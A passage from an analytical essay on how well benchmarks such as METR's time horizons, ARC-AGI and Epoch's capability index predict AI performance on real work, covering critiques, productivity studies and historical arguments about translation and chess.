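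This concern is realistic, because most of the long tasks have estimated times. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a consistent error in those estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the growth. He could not test this and asked METR for the data.

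METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable changes to the statistical model usually left time horizons within their existing, very wide confidence intervals. It identifies task selection as the most important source of uncertainty.

### Which tasks, and which people?

METR defends having few long tasks in its suite mainly by saying that it set out to measure the slope of the trend, not the exact horizon of any one model. Kwa argues that, for this purpose, including tasks that range from seconds to many hours matters more than precision at any one length. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the slope. This is a good defence for the years up to 2025, but it is weaker for the most recent models, whose results depend on the part of the suite with the fewest tasks and the least reliable human times.

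The emphasis on software is a bigger problem for measuring human-level AI, because the software horizon cannot show how close AI is to matching people across all kinds of work. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, and replies that it never claimed one horizon for all work. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

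In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two are only weakly correlated on tasks that involve understanding video. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, a rough guide to the hours they take, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

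METR's tasks are also less messy than most work. *The length of horizons* cites METR's "messiness" score, which counts how many of 16 complicating features a task has, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Tasks in the two main collections averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In one of the collections, each extra feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, after accounting for task length.

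Automatic scoring adds to this tidiness, because a program can pass code that a human reviewer would reject. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR tested early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. METR had read all the task descriptions and believed that an agent could solve the tasks without private knowledge, so missing information probably doesn't explain these failures. The sample was small and the agents are now old, so the study is better evidence that automatic scoring overstates ability than of how large the overstatement is today. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with far shorter time horizons on AI companies' own work.

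Developers can also train for the test. According to *How to game the METR plot*, many of METR's tasks in the range of a few hours were cybersecurity contests, and a company that knows the public topics can collect similar exercises without seeing METR's own questions. Kwa largely accepts the objection. He notes that a developer can turn anything a program can grade into a training exercise, so METR would need more realistic tasks than the companies' own to avoid overstating ability at all, and those are hard to make.

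METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project. An engineer who has worked on a program for years may fix in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer three hours, and METR says its times probably overestimate how long experts take in their usual jobs. It gives people and AI equally little background to make the comparison fair, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. That baseline is reasonable for a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer, but if the company is deciding whether to replace its senior engineer, the AI's horizon is much shorter because that engineer would finish the same tasks faster.

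A different human standard can make AI look better. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as METR's human testers, instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

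The comparison is fair in principle, but the rate is faster largely because the two curves have similar slopes, so a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. Suppose the human curve has a slope of b = 0.4 and the AI curve has b = 0.6. Each doubling of the AI's 50% horizon then moves the crossing point by three doublings, or a factor of eight. The human curve is also doubtful, because METR's testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with task difficulty. If METR counts those failures as inability, it sets the human standard too low and makes the estimated date of parity too early.

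## Observations of real work: do test results carry over?

Most METR tasks come with written instructions and a program that checks whether the AI succeeded, while office work usually has neither. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's chart often suggest AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, which assumes test results carry over to ordinary jobs.

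Suppose a manager at an online shop asks a programmer to make the checkout page faster. The programmer may know that another team is about to replace the payment software, so any work on that part would be wasted. The manager hasn't said how fast is fast enough, or whether it would be acceptable to drop a slow fraud check. An automatic test can time the page and check that payments go through, but it can't measure whether the next programmer will understand the code. Someone has to review the change before customers see it. An AI that passes a version of this task without these complications has shown only that it can do part of the job.

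People can remove some of these difficulties in advance. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes projects in which researchers set the goals, success criteria and validation methods, and AI agents wrote the code. One program, hifiasm, assembles a genome from many short fragments. A researcher first made the task of improving it resemble a benchmark by building a test with separate training and validation data. GPT-5.5 then made a useful improvement to the software, cutting its running time on real human genome data by nearly 15%.

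### Code that passes its tests

In METR's 2025 study of tasks from open-source projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%). METR reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none ready to add to the project as written. METR estimated that even the changes that passed every test needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take to do the whole task. The model's code may therefore still save time, if reading it doesn't take too long.

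In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three projects reviewed AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code with automatic tests. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. So if an agent passes 70% of such a benchmark, maintainers might accept its code for only about 35% of the problems.

Maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, could not revise their code after a review, as a human contributor would. The study is good evidence that automatic tests miss much of what maintainers want, but weaker evidence that the agents could not have met those requirements if asked.

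### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

A company that uses its own agents every day can observe many more tasks than an outside evaluator can. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimates of how often agents completed the tasks that its researchers had delegated to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

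| Estimated human time for the task | Completed without intervention, March | Completed without intervention, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's agents had done on tasks half as long.

Both the task lengths and the success rates are estimates. OpenAI grouped tasks by how much effort it thought a person would need, whereas METR times people where it can. OpenAI then estimated how many of the tasks agents had completed without human intervention, which is an imperfect measure of success. A researcher may step in because the agent is stuck, but also because an early result has made a different experiment more interesting. An agent can also finish without intervention but produce mediocre work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers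 interviewed for the post criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. This could greatly affect the overall success rate, because success varied widely with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the overall rate would be 52%. If they learned to give agents three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to about 66% even if the agents had not improved.

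An agent's success rate can also stay flat or fall while the agent improves, because people who find that it handles easy jobs well may start giving it harder ones. OpenAI's figures don't show which effect was larger. The company could separate them by giving old and new agents the same sample of past tasks, but it would need someone to judge the results.

Researchers evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, and that more than two-thirds of researchers had daily peaks averaging at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That trade was hypothetical, and running time measures activity rather than results. But a 46% success rate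 can be useful when failures do little harm and are easy to spot, since a researcher can start four attempts at different problems and keep the two or so that work.

### Are METR's horizons 33 times too long?

Naam used OpenAI's figures and the task-length data in the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do at work. A model card is a developer's description of a model and its test results.

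METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, so Naam extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The extrapolation predicts the time horizon METR would find for a model with a given ECI score. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for comparable models.

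Naam also compared the two companies' figures with the extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on September 1. This was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On these figures, Google's staff could expect agents to succeed four times in five only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes or less.

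OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's logistic curve needs only two points to fix it, and the two bands supply them if tasks of two to four hours count as 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 (the geometric midpoints). The curves through those points give the following horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

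October's 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his figure is at least consistent with the published rates. But his figure is far shorter than the shortest task in either band, and it depends heavily on assuming that the curve keeps its shape.

The rough calculation also suggests that his second claim, about growth, depends on the chosen success rate. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. In the calculation, the 80% horizon also grew slowly, by less than a third in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's new suite. Agents seem to have become much more likely to complete long tasks, but not much more dependable on short ones.

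#### Impossible tasks

Critics objected that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible for anyone to finish without help. A researcher may forget to give the agent access to a file, or ask it to make an unworkable idea work. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but nobody screens the tasks that researchers delegate in their daily work. If one delegated task in five were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, however short the tasks.

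Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap. Suppose 30% of OpenAI's delegated tasks in each band were impossible. October's success rates on the rest would be 66% and 50%, and the 80% horizon would be about 1.3 hours instead of 16 minutes. Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 7. The 30% figure is a guess, and it can't hold for every kind of work, because agents completed 79% of the monitoring tasks.

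The figure of 33 is therefore a poor estimate of how far tests exaggerate an agent's ability. The objection is weaker against Naam's wider argument that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real jobs, because that messiness includes impossible requests. A good employee notices that a file is missing and asks for it, or explains after an hour why the idea won't work.

#### The choice of index

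Another objection, which has some merit, is that ECI may be the wrong starting point, since any error in converting an ECI score into hours directly affects the ratio. Naam also made a comparison that does not depend on ECI, using *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that forecasts very rapid progress, and got ratios of 111 and 114. But a 2025 forecast can be too optimistic even if METR measures current models correctly, so this comparison is weak evidence about METR's chart.

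A better test uses METR's own numbers. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, about the longest the old suite could measure, would have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours if its success rate fell with task length as in the earlier example. That is still about 12 times the 16 minutes calculated from OpenAI's data. The slope in the earlier example was invented, so the factor of 12 is only illustrative, but a different index would probably not remove the gap.

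#### Differences between companies

If Anthropic is far ahead, the data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do. That might explain part of the larger ratios, which use the best models from any company, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's results with the horizon expected for similar models. To account for all of the 133, Anthropic would need a lead of seven doublings, or about two years at METR's recent pace. Epoch AI's index shows no lead close to that size. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

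Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. The Rundown AI describes Anthropic's measure, the share of research and development work that Claude leads under human supervision. This share can't be converted into a success rate for tasks of a given length.

A large gap remains after all three objections, although its size is very uncertain. The word "wrong" in Naam's title is too strong for METR's chart, which measures performance on self-contained tasks. METR has repeatedly warned against reading the chart as a share of jobs. But the word fairly describes forecasts that treat an 80% horizon on such tasks as the length of job an employer can safely leave to an agent.

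### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI gave AI models its own staff's work and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that designers often calibrate benchmarks to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people.

In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's employees do. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on Epoch's grading rubric, a list of things that good work should contain.

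Epoch then tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models compared met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A model can have a high average score without producing any acceptable work. Suppose a research article has to satisfy ten requirements, and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. Some requirements also matter more than others, and an article with a wrong main finding is not publishable even if most of its paragraphs are good.

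The faults Hong describes are mostly failures of judgment. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes it harder to fix these faults by having models check one another, and it is a reason to keep human graders even though they are slow and expensive.

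Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index but differed by 17 points on tasks from its staff's work. If the difference reflects more than the choice of tasks, two models with the same benchmark score can differ greatly in how well they do real work, which also strengthens the objection to Naam's use of the index.

Epoch is only one research organization, and its employees may have graded strictly because they were judging whether a machine could replace them. But employers decide whether work is good enough in much the same way, and the standard a company applies to its own staff is more realistic than an automated test.

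### Do programmers finish more?

If agents save time on real tasks, people who use them should finish more work. Early experiments seemed to confirm this. In two of them, programmers with AI assistance worked 21% and 56% faster on artificial tasks than those without it.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test how AI affects real work. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

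The result is out of date because the tools are from early 2025, and it comes from developers who knew their projects unusually well. The mismatch between measured and perceived speed is still a good reason not to rely on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others didn't submit the tasks they most wanted AI for. The trial probably missed some of the largest gains as a result, and METR considered its estimates weak evidence of the true effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as another line of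 research.

Two later studies looked at output instead of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting) doubled per developer. The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

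That is a large effect, and it counts against the idea that AI just adds broken code to projects. But a pull request can be anything from a corrected typo to a new feature. If managers counted pull requests to see whether developers had met the target, developers had a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, as Goodhart's law would predict. The reversal rate also doesn't capture code that works now but makes the program harder to change later.

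MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the highest figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise to match, which suggests that users gained less than the extra code might imply.

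Some of this difference would arise even if AI worked perfectly. Suppose a new feature takes 40 hours, of which programmers spend 10 writing code and 30 deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and waiting for other people. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the feature takes 31 hours, and the team can finish about 29% more features in the same time. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

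1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 0.25 and s is 10. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only 33%, because the other 30 hours remain. The example's resemblance to the 30% rise in releases is a coincidence, but the same mechanism could produce a gap like the one Demirer and colleagues found.

Faster programming can also make review slower. If a team's reviewers can handle 50 changes a week and its programmers start to submit 100, the queue grows by 50 a week, and programmers may have forgotten the details of a change by the time they return to it. The team can shorten the queue by reviewing less carefully, hiring reviewers or having AI do the reviewing. Less careful review risks lower quality, and AI review works only if the AI can spot the faults that its tests miss.

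OpenAI described a similar limit in its own laboratory in an earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company reported that its researchers were producing more code and running more experiments, but it expected bottlenecks to keep overall progress from rising as fast. An experiment still needs computing hardware and time to run, however quickly an agent writes its code.

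These limits can rise. Amdahl's law assumes that p stays the same, but p grows as agents take over testing, reviewing and planning. If AI sped up 90% of the 40 hours, instead of 25%, by a factor of ten, the feature would take 7.6 hours and the team would work more than five times as fast. Gains in finished work could therefore stay small for years while agents improve at coding, then rise quickly once they can do most of the remaining steps.

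## Theory and test batteries: does skill at one task indicate general ability?

An AI agent can write code very well and still be poor at the rest of a programmer's job. Skill at translation might be better evidence of general ability. According to an old argument, nobody can translate well without understanding what a text is about, so a machine that matched professional translators would have much of what makes people intelligent. The company Translated relied on a version of this argument when it treated parity with human translators as a sign of a coming singularity.

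### The box in the pen

The argument goes back to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who concluded from it that good automatic translation was out of reach. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he wrote that a good translator of a novel needs some imagination and some knowledge of the author's life and the society in which the story is set. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he gave an example that a small child could follow. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

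A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have separate words for the two. In "The toy box was in the pen", readers choose the enclosure at once because they know that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen, a fact the text doesn't mention. A program that relied on neighbouring words would choose the writing tool correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" but incorrectly in "The inkstand was in the pen".

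Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know an unlimited number of facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

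AI researchers later called tasks like this "AI-complete", meaning that only human-level AI could solve them. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the "NP-complete" problems of computer science. Computer scientists have proved that anyone who found a fast method for one NP-complete problem could convert it into a fast method for all the others. No one has proved anything similar for AI-complete tasks, and no one knows how to convert a good translation program into a program that works well as a manager.

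Translating as well as a professional takes much less than translating perfectly, which is at least as hard as answering every yes-or-no question. For example, a translator might be given this text: "If 8,633 is a prime number, Maria wins the bet. Otherwise Paolo does. The winner went home happy." The usual Italian word for the winner is *vincitrice* if Maria won and *vincitore* if Paolo did, so a translator choosing between them has to work out whether 8,633 is prime. (It is 89 times 97, so Paolo won.) A writer could hide any yes-or-no question in a text this way. But a professional could avoid the arithmetic here by writing *chi ha vinto*, "whoever won".

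Language models got past Bar-Hillel's example by acquiring something like the encyclopedia he had ruled out. They learned it from enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to write it down fact by fact. The benchmark WinoGrande contains thousands of similar puzzles, modelled on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader must know about sizes to tell what "it" means. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made WinoGrande the zero point of their difficulty scale and thought that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably do extremely well on it. Neither model came close to matching people across all other tasks. Newer models still get some sentences of this kind wrong, such as the Last Translation Benchmark's example of the two male nurses.

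Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong that no imaginable program could handle his sentence. His concession that a whole scientific article might contain no such sentences was more plausible. If they are that rare, a machine can match professionals on average while failing on most such sentences, so parity on ordinary texts is weak evidence that the machine has the knowledge his argument depends on.

### Chess and the first-step fallacy

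Researchers once said much the same about chess. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't do anything except play chess. People use planning, memory and judgment to play chess, so it was natural to assume that a machine would need them too. The argument about translation rests on the same assumption.

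The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers made a more general mistake, which was to believe that early success on a problem shows that the final goal is within reach. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited Bar-Hillel with the idea of this "first-step fallacy" and wrote that climbing a hill should not assure anyone that they will reach the sky if they keep going.

Bar-Hillel's 1960 paper shows how the early success can mislead. A program might cut the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80, and appear to have done more than 99% of the work. But about 80 remain when four words still have three possible meanings each (3⁴ = 81), and choosing the right meanings for those four may require knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel gave the name "80% fallacy" to the belief that the last fifth of such a job takes a quarter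 as much effort as the rest. He expected it to take many times more.

This is a good argument against extrapolating from a first success to a final one, but it can't show that the final step is impossible. Critics who have tried to name the impossible step have a poor record. For example, machines have since done what Bar-Hillel said they couldn't.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible to reproduce. He argued that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and fail to notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard partly because they are not very good at it. If Moravec is right, how hard a task is for people is a bad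 guide to how hard it is for a machine. This fits the very short time horizon that METR's Thomas Kwa estimated for making coffee.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet responded to these doubts by defining a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, and he treated skill as only the result of that process. The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from those it had practised.

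For example, two people might speak Portuguese equally well, though one grew up speaking Spanish and studied for six years, while the other knew only Korean and studied for one year. The Korean speaker has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense. Deep Blue played chess very well but showed almost no intelligence in this sense, because its engineers had supplied the knowledge and it could not learn a different game.

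The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea with puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Language models did badly for five years, until developers gave them time to reason before answering. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, using a great deal of computation.

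ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the format and made the rules harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best score of 24% in that year's contest, at 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner scored 91.25%.

In ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the grids became small games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, gave the two models 0.43% and 0.18%. By September a model had almost a perfect score. These are some of the figures from ARC Prize's *Results*:

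| Listed in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

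High scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were a poor guide to scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on the puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. Some of the gap on the games may come from differences in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps track of what has happened. ARC Prize's list doesn't say which harness each model used.

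A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and a Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including none, so memory evidently limited it more than reasoning did. Faisal reports that the best Standard score by December was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2.

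Which figure is fairer depends on the comparison. People who play the games remember what they tried a minute ago, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning gives the model a handicap that no human player has. But a system that needs its developer's own memory software is a less general learner than one that needs only plain notes.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it counts this result as surpassing human parity on efficiency.

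That result is impressive on Chollet's terms, but it covers only part of his definition. The action count measures how much practice a player needs inside the game. It leaves out what the model learned in training. A large language model trains on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and possibly on many similar games. A human player also brings prior experience, but far less.

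Human engineers also contribute to a system's score. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest system, built around an open-weight model, that scored 87.2 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6 on ARC-AGI-3. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, separate agents write and test small programs, and another agent revises their answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder attributes the scores to many design choices rather than to any one component. In Chollet's terms, the system started with the knowledge built into these choices, so part of the credit for the learning belongs to Frieder.

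*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. ARC Prize largely agrees. It said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The designers also built each version from tasks that machines were bad at when they made it, so a very low first score is weak evidence of how general those machines were. The time machines take to reach near-perfect scores is more interesting. They took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and about six months to master ARC-AGI-3.

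### What the common factor shows

Models that are good at one benchmark are usually good at others, which is evidence against Dreyfus and Chollet. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared two capability scores based on different sets of benchmarks. One of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the method of Ho and colleagues. Across 118 model versions, the correlation between the scores was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

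The method treats a benchmark score as the outcome of a contest between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and that of GPT-5 at its strongest setting at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score σ(−0.8), or 31%, and GPT-5 would score σ(1.3), or 79%.

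In practice only the scores are known, so a program has to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope from them. It adjusts these values to reduce the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

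The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would not change its results. Neither would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. To settle on one scale, Ho and colleagues fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The published index uses a different scale, which, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither scale is fixed to human performance, so the index can show that one model is ahead of another, but no score on it represents human level.

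Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, but on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. Estimated capability also accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale, even though the method uses no information about how long tasks take. A typical single benchmark accounted for 62% of that variation. So a score on one test gives some information about performance on very different tests.

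It is hard to say why models' scores on different tests rise together. In a school with pupils aged five to twelve, taller children spell better because both height and spelling ability increase with age. Height therefore predicts spelling fairly well, but growing taller doesn't improve it. Models released between 2020 and 2026 differ in much the same way. Later ones have had more computing, more data and better training for every subject at once, which would make their scores rise together even if each ability were separate.

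Comparing models of similar overall strength is a fairer test and makes their differences easier to see. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that used images, while Gemini models did the opposite. They read this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also differed clearly on Epoch's staff work, despite nearly tying on Epoch's index.

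A strong common factor can make individual tests harder to interpret. If scores on different mathematics tests correlate with coding scores almost as strongly as with one another, they lack the distinctness that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* requires, and a company can't cite a mathematics score as proof of mathematical ability in particular.

A correlation also does not measure how high the scores are. If every model scored half as much on test B as on test A, the two tests would correlate perfectly, but a model could exceed the human average on A and remain far below the human average on B. This is the main reason that correlated benchmarks do not show that a model that matches humans at translation will match them at other tasks.

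Finally, the factor can reflect only what the benchmarks contain. *Frontier Lag* lists coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing. Such a collection may be narrow. In the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 81% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer. If most tests reward short, checkable answers, the factor may partly reflect that shared format.

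Bean and colleagues also found that 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas. Their review covers six leading conferences up to 2024, so it misses benchmarks that companies publish themselves, and agreement between two reviewers of the same article was only moderate. They recommend testing each part of a composite ability separately, which a single index can't do.

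### Ten abilities instead of one

Hendrycks and colleagues did this for AGI as a whole. They began with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. From it they took ten abilities and gave each 10% of a total AGI score, with 100% meaning the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. Their results from October 2025 were:

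| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for storing memories come from questions such as "What was on the shopping list I mentioned earlier today?" Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by letting a model reread very long records, and they expect this workaround to fail on jobs that take weeks. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the workaround. Its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when better software preserved its earlier reasoning.

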